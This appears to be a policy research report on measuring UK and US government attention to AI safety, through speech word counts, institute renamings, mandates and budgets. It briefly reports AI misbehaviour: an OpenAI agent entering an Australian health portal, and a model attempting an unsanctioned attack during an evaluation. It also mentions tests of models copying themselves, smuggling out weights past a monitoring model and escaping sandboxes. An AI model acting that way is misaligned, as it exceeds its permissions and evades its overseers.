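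The marker doesn't show how long the missing passage was, so an analyst can't correct the speech's length or its rate. The cuts are also unlikely to be random, because ministers often talk about safety when they compare their record with the other party's, and officials are most likely to remove those passages.

Officials also have to judge what counts as political. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025), the prime minister said he disagreed with the previous government and that the state "shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". The passage is still in the published text. If officials had cut it, the speech would have lost one of its four uses of "safety", and the one that best shows how Starmer ranked safety. Party conference speeches are a larger gap, because they are given at party events and GOV.UK doesn't publish them. An analyst can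 record the markers and look for a video or the party's own text.

News reports are a poor substitute for transcripts. The Cabinet Office's press release for Narayan's speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), went online nearly two hours before the transcript. It quotes him on Britain's "technological capabilities and institutions", whereas the transcript has "our technical capabilities, our institutions". *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) used the release's wording. The difference is trivial here, but a corpus built from press coverage may contain sentences the minister never spoke.

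### When someone else chooses the subject

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, requested the December 2025 debate on "AI safety". According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces Hansard, he defined the term as the possibility of AI systems directly harming or killing people, including by escaping human control. Narayan had to reply, so he could hardly avoid the word "safety".

Narayan used "safety" eight times, but two of those were in the name of the Online Safety Act and one was in thanking Mohamed for securing the debate, which leaves five. In the site's ministerial extracts, he used "growth" nine times, or seven without the names of government schemes. He began with investment and growth zones, partly because another MP had asked about growth. He never used "control", even though Mohamed had made it part of the definition. That may show a lack of interest, but he was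 also short of time and had questions to answer on chatbots, health advice and sign language.

When a minister mentions safety in reply to a debate that a backbencher called on the subject, the reply is better evidence of the backbencher's concern than of the government's attention. Analysts who only count "safety" in ministers' remarks would miss this difference. They can account for it by recording who chose the subject of each debate and reporting ministers' own statements separately from their replies.

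The extracts labelled as ministerial also include remarks by Anneliese Dodds, a backbench Labour MP who was asking Narayan for a date for the government's promised AI bill. A program that relied on the label would count her demand for compulsory testing of advanced models as government policy.

Select committees choose their subjects too, but a witness can arrive with something to announce. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham on 30 November about the risk of losing control of AI systems that help to build their successors, Burnham had already told the Liaison Committee, in answer to its first question, that he had "something significant to say about AI". He had evidently planned to raise the danger whatever the committee asked, although Byrne's transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) might suggest that he was only following Byrne's lead.

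Burnham also read out passages of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. A program would attribute these sentences to the prime minister. They are good evidence of what he wanted Parliament to hear, but an analyst tracking ministers' vocabulary should code quotations separately.

### Three prime ministers on AI

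The cleanest small comparison is between three prime ministers. Sunak (2023) gave *Prime Minister's speech on AI* a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Starmer spoke at the launch of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Burnham made his statement four months after taking office. The counts below exclude titles and headings. Burnham's column uses the press office's account, including its three summary points. Lengths are rounded.

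| | Sunak, Oct 2023 | Starmer, Jan 2025 | Burnham, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,170 | 2,120 | 850 |
| "Safety" | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| "Control" over AI | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| "Safety" and "control" together, per 1,000 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| "Risk" and "risks" | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Those about harm from AI | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 6.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

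Danger language almost vanished in January 2025 and had returned by November 2026. The fall is clearest in the word "risk", which Starmer used five times but only once about harm from AI. Another use is about a stroke patient's risk of paralysis, and the other three urge boldness, including a warning that "the far bigger risk" was being left behind. An analyst who counted the word without reading each use in context would miss most of the fall.

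A dictionary limited to "safety" detects the return but understates it. Burnham's text uses "safety" at a slightly lower rate than Sunak's, but its combined rate for "safety" and "control" is about twice Sunak's. Some of the higher rate comes from repetition, since a press release makes its main point in the summary, the opening paragraph and the quotation. Burnham's five uses of "control" amount to three different statements. Counting each statement once would lower the combined rate to about 7, still well above Sunak's.

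Adding "control" also produces new false hits, which the table leaves out. Starmer used the word only once, to boast that Britain was "in control of our regulatory regime".

Sunak and Burnham differed most in how likely they thought the danger was, which a count does not capture. Sunak listed biological weapons, terrorism and crime, and put the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told the public not to lose sleep over it. Burnham made loss of control his main subject, saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. A coder could record this difference by marking whether the speaker describes the harm in each passage as remote, possible or near.

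Sunak and Starmer differed much less in their policies on regulation than in their language. Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Starmer promised to "test and understand AI before we regulate it".

These three texts can't show how much of the change was due to the occasion. Sunak was preparing for a summit on safety, and Starmer was launching a plan about opportunities. Burnham spoke three days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' systems. He said the attackers had used AI tools. He might have said far less about danger in a speech to investors that week.

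### Danger without the expected words

Searching for both "safety" and "control" would still miss a relevant passage in Narayan's October speech. A search with either dictionary would find his promise to put the public's safety first. But his plainest statement about control, that Britain must build "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge", contains neither word. He also spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence". GOV.UK prints the term as two words there and in Sunak's speech, so a search for "superintelligence" would miss both.

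The speech also had a harder message for companies. According to Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, Narayan said a breach of British cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". He told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Here "control" means a company managing its risks, not humans staying in charge of machines, and a codebook should separate these related meanings. News at the time helps to explain the tone. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI had told Australian officials only in September.

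The same problem affects the central proposal in Burnham's statement, a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes the G20 will agree during its presidency in 2027. He set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene
- governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
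- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The first guardrail deals with human control more than the others do, but its official wording does not include the words "safety", "risk" or "control".

The release is also inconsistent about the Compact's subject. Burnham calls it a compact "on AI safety" in his quotation, while the text above has only "on AI". The second wording would leave room for a text about adoption, which became the focus of the New Delhi summit. Burnham had suggested a global AI agreement by 22 September, when *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The November statement added the name, the four guardrails and a promise that the AI Security Institute would publish proposed standards before the next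 G20 meeting, in Miami.

The Compact is only a proposal so far, so it is evidence of what Burnham wants to be seen pursuing. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it needs the United States and China. The first evidence of other governments' views will be whether they keep the first guardrail in a draft, since it is the most demanding. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more powerful systems.

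### The same minister before different audiences

Sunak's speech of October 2023 is often used to represent the period when Britain put safety first. Four months earlier, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he had told a technology audience that it was "a moment of huge opportunity" and promised to make Britain the best country in which to start and grow a company. An analyst who used the June speech to represent 2023 would find a much smaller decline in safety language afterwards.

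The reverse happened under Starmer's government. A month after Starmer's speech on growth, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle spoke to defence and foreign policy officials in Germany about threats to "our people, their way of life". In the same speech, he renamed the AI Safety Institute (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In April 2026 his successor, Liz Kendall, praised a defence think tank for treating technology as a defining feature of national security (*Rebuilding Britain for the new world*).

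Narayan's speeches make the best test, because he held an AI post throughout 2026. In February he told start-up founders about the Great Exhibition of 1851, where London showed the world its new consumer goods (Narayan, 2026, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*). In October he told an audience at Imperial College London about the first factory inspectors, whom Parliament created in 1833 after children had suffered in the mills. Both examples come from the industrial revolution, but the first is about its products and the second is about regulating its harms.

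His phrase "machines that serve us" also predates the change. He called it his personal motto on 8 July, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He went on to talk about spreading opportunity, women in research and open source software, which he wanted to do for AI what it had done for earlier technology. In October he followed the same phrase with a point about keeping humans in charge, and he now gave openly distributed models as a reason that Britain could not protect itself alone. Word counts would pick up the repeated phrase but not the large change in framing.

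The change may be due to the OpenAI incident, which became public two weeks after the July hearing. It may also reflect a difference in topic and audience, since the hearing was part of an inquiry into business and jobs, and its chair began by asking for Britain's theory of growth. An analyst could separate the two explanations by following annual events, such as London Tech Week or the Munich conference, where the audience stays roughly the same each year. One speech a year is a small sample, so such a series would take time to become useful.

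### What 1.5 million speeches show

Studies of many parliaments can average out some of these accidents. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) analyses 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including Britain's, between January 2023 and April 2026. It covers what politicians say about AI and work, not AI safety as a whole.

Chueri and Törnberg first searched for speeches on AI and automation using broad dictionaries in many languages, because later steps could remove false hits but not recover missed speeches. That left 19,411 speeches. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then processed each one in its original language and kept 5,317 that connected AI with work. For each of these, it recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker favoured. They gave the model the text but not the speaker's party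 family or whether the party was in government.

The validation is unusually thorough for this field. On 538 speeches coded by a person, the model's decisions about relevance had a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 95.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.947. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.893 for threats and opportunities and 0.878 for responses. A second person coded 190 deliberately hard cases, on which kappa for relevance fell to 0.679.

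Those scores justify some confidence in the totals but less in the trends, because the main text doesn't give scores by year. The frame scores also cover only speeches that both the human and the model judged relevant.

| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for workers | 2.3% |

The regulation and "threat" categories both include topics other than safety, so these shares do not show that parliaments prefer growth to safety by more than two to one. The largest topic within regulation, at 36.1%, is copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight together make up only 13.0%. Within the "threat" category, 14.8% is about falling behind in the AI economy, so Starmer's warning about being left behind could count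 as a threat.

The shares also pool more than three years, so they show the overall balance of debate but not whether it changed. Speeches that matched the AI dictionaries rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the proportion of them that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The study concentrates on full sittings of lower houses, so it would leave out committee hearings such as Burnham's.

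### How entering office can look like a change of mind

After allowing for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition parties leaned more towards threat and regulation. The differences between party families were larger. Speakers from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear diagnosis, while those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs.

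The study does not establish that taking office causes the difference, because parties that win elections may differ from those that lose in ways the model doesn't capture. But a causal effect is plausible, since ministers are responsible for the economy and have their own programmes to defend. If the effect is real, it can create a false national trend. Suppose two parties make equal numbers of speeches and then swap places between government and opposition.

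| Invented example: speeches presenting AI as an opportunity | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 80% (government) | 60% (opposition) |
| Party B | 60% (opposition) | 80% (government) |
| All government speeches | 80% | 80% |
| All speeches | 70% | 70% |

Party B has become much more enthusiastic about AI since the election, but neither the government's language nor parliament's has changed. A journalist who follows Party B may therefore wrongly report that the country has changed its mind. Labour could easily be misread this way, because it campaigned in opposition on binding rules for the most powerful models and launched a growth plan six months after taking office in July 2024. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing governments with governments and oppositions with oppositions, and by also reporting all parties together.

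Holding office can't explain the gap between Sunak and Starmer, since both were prime minister when they spoke. Nor does it explain the warnings from Burnham's government. Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him and that his team was trying to fit it into other plans. If he had followed the average pattern in the 33 parliaments, he would have talked mainly about opportunity once in office, as his government's first AI announcement did in July. The warnings came later, after the July incident, from ministers with a strong incentive to sound reassuring. They are therefore somewhat stronger evidence of real concern than the same words would have been from the opposition.

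## Institute names and mandates

A public body's mandate guides its staff's work for years, while a minister's tone can change from one speech to the next. Mandates can also help show whether a renamed institute's work has changed, which word counts leave unclear. Britain, for example, replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. The most direct way to find out whether the work also changed is to compare the institute's tasks before and after the renaming.

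### Britain's institute, task by task

The comparison uses three documents: the UK government's November 2023 overview of the institute, its February 2025 announcement of the new name, and *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025.

| Task | Overview, Nov 2023 | Announcement, Feb 2025 | Agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, details withheld |
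| Fraud, child sexual abuse and similar crime | Only "cyber-criminality" | Yes, with a new team | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Testing models' safeguards | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out | Not a research area |
| Privacy harms | Yes | Not mentioned | Not a research area |
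| Society's resilience to widespread AI | Partly | Not mentioned | Yes, new for 2025 |

The institute has a team working on loss of control, called Autonomous Systems, although the announcement alone would suggest that it had dropped the subject. The team built a benchmark of 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one test, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. Press releases are a poor guide to an institute's mandate because officials write them to publicise what is new.

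The clearest loss is work on bias. In 2023 officials planned to evaluate "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and suggested research on detecting bias in training data. None of the agenda's six risk areas covers these subjects. Privacy also disappeared from the list, although ministers never announced its removal.

The overview never mentioned "freedom of speech", so it is harder to say what the institute lost when ministers ruled it out. The closest tasks concerned disinformation and effects on democracy, and some of that work continued. In September 2025 the institute published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters. Kraus describes the exclusion as backpedalling on a pledge to study bias and misinformation, which is fair for bias but overstates the change for misinformation.

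Some of the supposedly new work was already in scope in 2023, including cooperation with the defence and national security community. Open-source systems were also in scope then, before Kyle told the select committee that he had instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The criminal misuse team was new, as was the research on resilience, which covers overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. These subjects belong to the broad meaning of safety, so the renamed institute gave up one part of the broad agenda and took on another.

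The institute's intended audience became narrower. According to their *About us* pages, the AI Safety Institute's mission was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity", while the AI Security Institute's is to give governments scientific knowledge of the dangers of advanced AI. Neither mission statement uses "safety" or "security" outside the institute's name, so a word count would not show this change. The 2023 overview also proposed helping the public to report harms from AI, whereas the agenda's three routes to impact are informing governments, developing international protocols and working with AI companies.

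The institute's formal relationship to those companies did not change. It was not a regulator in 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it still cannot compel companies to share their models. Its tasks grew again in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

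### What "security" means in the new name

The 2023 overview used "AI safety" in its usual broad sense but defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them or steal information. By that definition, an "AI Security Institute" would defend AI systems against hackers and would have little reason to study bioweapons or runaway agents.

In 2025, ministers used "security" for serious risks to the nation and its citizens, so they evidently meant something different from the 2023 definition. An analyst who codes the institute's new name by that earlier definition would therefore record a drastic narrowing that did not happen.

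Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, provides a good example of "security" replacing "safety". The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, published a day after the agenda, describes the team's subject as risks "to safety and security" from systems that are not under human control. The institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for researchers seeking grants, covers how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These are the standard questions about loss of control, but an earlier text would probably have used "safety" instead of "security".

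### The American institute

The US institute's mandate changed much more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) sets out its original remit. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds two tasks that are not in the department's release: mitigating algorithmic discrimination and enabling privacy-preserving AI. The department set out the new remit, for CAISI, in June 2025.

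| Task | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for the security of AI | Yes | Yes, voluntary |
| Standards for the safety of AI | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Evaluating advanced models | Yes | Yes, for national security risks |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination and privacy | Yes, according to Akin Gump | Not mentioned |
| Working with allied countries' institutes | Yes | Not mentioned |
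| Assessing rivals' AI and international competition | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Opposing foreign regulation of US technology | Not mentioned | Yes |

CAISI's mandate still includes testing, but with a narrower scope. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude loss of control, which was still mostly a prediction in 2025, though the incidents of 2026 weaken that reading. CAISI must also look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems.

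The last task in the table, opposing foreign rules, is advocacy, while the other tasks are technical. It could create a conflict of interest, because if CAISI published evidence of a serious danger in an American model, it might strengthen the case for the foreign regulation it is supposed to resist. CAISI is also to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. Neither task would prevent honest evaluations, but both give companies more reason to see CAISI as their representative.

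In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce presented a strategy for the institute based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The June 2025 statement, by contrast, uses "safety" only in the institute's former name.

In 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would make CAISI permanent by putting it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill is at an early stage, and any resulting law could keep or change the tasks CAISI was given in 2025. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a presidential order also asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. Pre-release testing was among the old institute's best-known work, so the order suggests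 that the administration did not object to testing itself.

### The international network

The network that links these bodies has also been renamed. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and was still "the Network of AISIs" in the British agenda of May 2025. By 12 February 2026, the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had appeared in a post listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The members met under that name in Seoul in July.

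The new title contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it describes the network's methods but not their purpose. Some governments, however, kept the word "safety". According to the same list, Britain signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security" in June.

### Why the word became costly

In the United States, "safety" had become a partisan term. Kraus describes a belief, common in some Republican circles, that the term is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship on race and gender. President Trump later signed an order against "woke AI". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the US institute's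 new name, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

The association had some basis. In its broad sense, "AI safety" includes misinformation and discrimination, and Akin Gump's summary suggests that discrimination was part of the American institute's original mandate. The association could still hurt people who worked only on bioweapons or loss of control, because "safety" covered both kinds of work.

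*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, had sent outside research partners a revised agreement. NIST had reportedly removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and asked them to make reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The June remit is consistent with this report, but confirming it would require comparing the two agreements. If the report is right, the revision is better evidence of demotion than the renaming, because NIST used it to tell scientists what to work on.

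British ministers were more concerned about sounding pessimistic. In his Munich speech announcing the renaming, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then added that none of AI's benefits were possible without mitigating its risks. He told the select committee that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. The exclusion of "bias or freedom of speech" closely resembles the American complaint and came three days after JD Vance criticised AI regulation in Paris. The timing makes American influence plausible, but neither Kyle's letter nor the announcement mentions it.

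### Testing for substitution with published work

To separate substitution from real change, an analyst can start by coding each body's tasks and ignoring titles, as in the tables above. A task counts as kept if the body must still do it, whatever the new wording. But a task can stay in the mandate after everyone has stopped working on it, so the next step is to classify what the body published before and after the change.

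The British institute's list of posts allows a small trial. It has 23 posts from 2024 and 41 from 2026, up to 26 October. The table gives each post one code, based on its title and one-sentence summary. Posts about funding or partnerships that name a risk get the code for that risk.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and cyber security | 1 (4%) | 13 (32%) |
| Loss of control and misbehaving models | 2 (9%) | 11 (27%) |
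| Effects on people and society | 2 (9%) | 4 (10%) |
| Evaluation methods, tools and general testing | 11 (48%) | 9 (22%) |
| Partnerships and institute news | 7 (30%) | 4 (10%) |

The institute continued to post about loss of control after its name changed. The 2026 posts include tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, a benchmark for escapes from sandboxes (sealed test environments), and an investigation into why a model called Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack during one of the institute's evaluations. The codes come from a single reading, and some are debatable. If the posts on cheating in evaluations and on what sandboxed agents can learn about their surroundings were moved to the methods row, nine posts on loss of control would remain, still far more than in 2024.

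The rise in misuse posts is hard to interpret. In 2024 the institute often reported several risks together. One update that May, counted here as general testing, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities as well as safeguards. By 2026 the institute was publishing separate posts on single subjects. Nine of the 13 misuse posts are about cyber security, which may reflect the rapid improvement of models at hacking as much as any instruction from ministers. The institute also withholds some of its most sensitive work, so its effort on chemical and biological risks can't be measured from published posts.

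No title or summary from either year mentions bias, so the task that ministers removed from the mandate had produced little visible work, at least in this list. A fuller study would have to read the papers and evaluation results behind the posts, which might include tests for bias that the summaries don't mention.

Posts about loss of control rose from two in 2024 to 11 in 2026, but a count of words in the titles would have suggested the opposite trend. "Safety" is in five of the 23 titles from 2024 (22%) and four of the 41 from 2026 (10%), including one where it is part of the Australian institute's name.

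The list includes only three joint posts by the British and American institutes. In late 2024 they tested two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. The Kimi K3 assessment fits CAISI's new task of assessing foreign AI, but three posts are too few to show that CAISI had stopped testing American systems.

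### Protecting the work or narrowing it

A new name can protect work that has become politically vulnerable. MacKenzie attributed the survival of the American institute's core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. A body called the AI Safety Institute would have been an easy target for an administration that associated the word "safety" with censorship. Under its new name, it had a Republican sponsor in Congress a year later. The argument that the change protected the institute is reasonable, though we can't know whether it would have closed otherwise.

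Carvao (2025) argues in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the change marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. A name and the announcement that goes with it can also affect which projects staff propose. In 2023 a researcher at the British institute who wanted to test a model for racial bias could have cited its evaluation plans, but after February 2025 a manager could have cited the government's announcement as a reason to refuse.

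Critics also worry about whom the renamed bodies serve. The AI Now Institute saw the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards defence, and warned that the cyber vulnerabilities of frontier models could themselves threaten national security. According to the announcement, the partnership's purpose was to assess risks, which is different from deploying models. AI Now's concern would be more justified if the British institute began helping the armed forces adopt systems it was also supposed to assess.

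In Britain, the task comparison supports the argument that the change protected the institute's work, except on bias and privacy. In the US, the new remit protected model testing but also narrowed it, and gave the testers commercial and diplomatic interests to defend.

### Counting with and without the name

When an institute drops "safety" from its name, the word also disappears from the name in every later document that gives it in full, as Britain's progress report of January 2026 illustrated. The British renaming also added "security", so word counts can suggest that drafters replaced one term with the other even when the rest of their wording hasn't changed. Suppose two 2,000-word speeches, one from before the British renaming and one from after, each give the institute's full name four times and otherwise use "safety" three times and "security" twice. The renaming alone would reduce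 the count of "safety" from seven to three and raise the count of "security" from two to six.

| Uses per 1,000 words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety", all uses | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| "Security", all uses | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Safety", without the name | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Security", without the name | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the raw count, "safety" drops from more than three times as common as "security" to half as common, solely because of the institute's name. The same effect appears in real documents. The first three uses of "security" in Narayan's October 2026 speech are all in the institute's name.

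To keep name changes from affecting the results, an analyst can replace every old and new form of the institute's name with a neutral marker such as "INSTITUTE" before counting. The list of names should include foreign institutes, the international network and acronyms. Britain's institute kept the acronym "AISI" when its name changed, so text that used only the acronym would show no change, while text that used the full name would. Text copied from websites needs particular care because a program that downloads a 2024 post today may pick up the institute's current name from the page's header or footer.

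The new American and international names also distort counts of other dictionary terms. "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" adds a hit for "innovation", which many analysts would count as opportunity language. The network's title adds "evaluation", which a broad safety dictionary might include. The same neutral marker solves both problems.

Analysts should still publish the count that includes names, because it shows what a reader of the documents would see. They should also report how often each document mentions the institute, since a government that stopped mentioning it would send a different signal from one that used its new name. They should record the renaming as a single dated decision, so that they don't count it 50 times when a report names the institute 50 times.

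## Budgets, staff and legal powers

A renamed institute can keep all its tasks and still lose the money and staff it needs to carry them out. Comparing budgets can reveal such a loss, but the figures should come from the same stage of the spending process. Ministers announce a sum, and a spending review sets what each department may spend over several years. The department then allocates its share to programmes, and Parliament approves each year's spending in documents called Estimates. After the year ends, the department's accounts report the outturn, which is the money it actually spent.

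Counting "safety" in budget announcements doesn't measure any of these stages. The UK government's March 2024 release, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, reports on the AI Safety Institute's progress under the heading "AI Safety Institute update", but the new money next to that passage was for another body, the Alan Turing Institute. The "AI Security" section of HM Treasury's October 2026 plan never uses the word "safety" but lists £415 million. A word count would rank the 2024 release above the 2026 section.

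### Following £240 million

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran Britain's institute until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government abolished the department. The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In October, DSIT (2025) split the £240 million into £60 million a year for the financial years 2026/27 to 2029/30. A UK government press release that month repeated the total, as did the progress report on the plan in January 2026 and DSIT's annual report in July. All five mentions refer to the same £240 million, so adding them together would give a false total of £1.2 billion.

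The £240 million comes to £60 million a year, a 9% cut from the institute's 2025/26 allocation of £66 million even before inflation. The UK government nevertheless wrote in the progress report that the money would "expand work on frontier model testing". A footnote to the October plans describes the funding more accurately as "planned activity to maintain current operations".

### The institute's money since 2023

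The institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI models, to which Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023. GrantForward, a database of research funders, preserves an early description of the institute that calls this "initial funding". The table below starts with that sum, and its last column converts each amount to 2025/26 prices, on the rough assumption that prices rose by 4% in 2024/25 and 3% in 2025/26 and will rise by 2% a year after that. A full study should use the Treasury's latest inflation series.

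| Item | Cash | Status | In 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce and institute, from 2023 | £100m in total | Announced | About £107m |
| AI Safety Summit, 2023/24 | £27.7m | Spent | £30m |
| Safety research grants, May 2024 | Up to £8.5m | Announced | £9m |
| Institute, 2025/26 | £66m | Planned | £66m |
| Institute, 2026/27 | £60m | Planned | £59m |
| Institute, 2027/28 | £60m | Planned | £58m |
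| Institute, 2028/29 | £60m | Planned | £57m |
| Institute, 2029/30 | £60m | Planned | £55m |
| Extra for the institute, October 2026 | £120m | Announced | Depends on the years |

The only figure for money actually spent is the cost of the Bletchley summit, which DSIT's *Response* (2024) disclosed after a freedom of information request. An analyst should keep it separate from the institute's funding, or "AI safety spending" would appear to drop in 2024/25 just because Britain didn't host a summit that year. The figure for research grants comes from Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The institute directed these grants, so they may have come out of the £100 million, and adding the two could count some money twice.

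The £100 million was a lump sum, so the series has no annual figures for the institute before 2025/26. If the money covered the two financial years to March 2025, it came to about £50 million a year, and the £66 million for 2025/26 was a rise of about a quarter after inflation. The timing is a guess, since a new body usually spends less in its first year. This is still a better comparison than "£100 million in 2023, £240 million in 2025", which compares a start-up grant with a four-year total and makes it look as if funding more than doubled.

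The evidence for the planned fall after 2025/26 is stronger. At 2% inflation, the institute's £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than its £66 million did in 2025/26. Keeping pace with inflation over the four years would have cost about £277 million, about £37 million more than the settlement.

The extra £120 million of October 2026 would make up for this and leave over £80 million for real growth, provided the institute gets all of it by March 2030. The Treasury's entry for the £120 million gives no years. The money would raise the annual budget to £100 million if spread over the three years from 2027/28, but would add only £12 million a year if spread over ten. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also mentions another spending review to come, which could change the funding for the later years again.

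### Staff

The institute had more than 30 technical staff according to its early description, and more than 100 by January 2026 according to the progress report. DSIT's annual report in July also gave "over a 100". Technical staff therefore at least roughly tripled, and much of that growth probably came after "safety" was removed from the institute's name. This is good evidence that the renaming did not begin a rundown of the institute.

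Both figures are minimums and leave out policy and operations staff, so they can't show whether the institute grew or shrank between January and July 2026. Headcount could also rise while the budget falls. £66 million divided among 100 technical staff is £660,000 each, far more than a salary, so much of the money must pay for other things, such as other staff, computing and grants. Managers could protect jobs for a while by cutting that other spending.

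### From plan to outturn

DSIT warned that its October 2025 plans were a guide and would "not necessarily reconcile to outturn data". The gap between planned and actual spending can be large. The National Audit Office (2025) found that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25. DSIT (2026) reported an underspend of £862.5 million in its accounts for the following year.

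Most of the second underspend is weak evidence of priorities, because about £541 million of it was in day-to-day spending that departments find hard to predict or control. That included £315 million set aside for exchange-rate changes on European programmes. The underspend on capital, which includes research, was £132.4 million, or 1%. Of that, £21.3 million, about a third of the safety institute's annual budget, was in the department's AI group because of its supercomputer project. Spending on growth can therefore also fall short of what was announced.

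This comparison cannot be made for the institute because it was a directorate inside DSIT, not a separate public body, and has no line in the department's main spending tables. The accounts do include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research. ARIA's allocation for 2025/26 was £184 million and the accounts show £152 million, though the two figures may not cover quite the same spending. A similar gap at the institute would not appear in the main tables.

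### What the government gave to computing, adoption and growth

Most of the money on the growth side is for computing power and companies.

| Purpose | Public money | Period given |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding public computing power | £2bn | To 2030 |
| National supercomputer in Edinburgh | £750m | None |
| Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British firms | Up to £500m | None |
| AI research through UKRI | £1.6bn | Four years |
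| AI hardware plan | £1.1bn | None |
| AI and technology adoption programmes | £150m | None |
| Local adoption in five AI Growth Zones | £25m | None |
| AI Security Institute | £240m | Four years |

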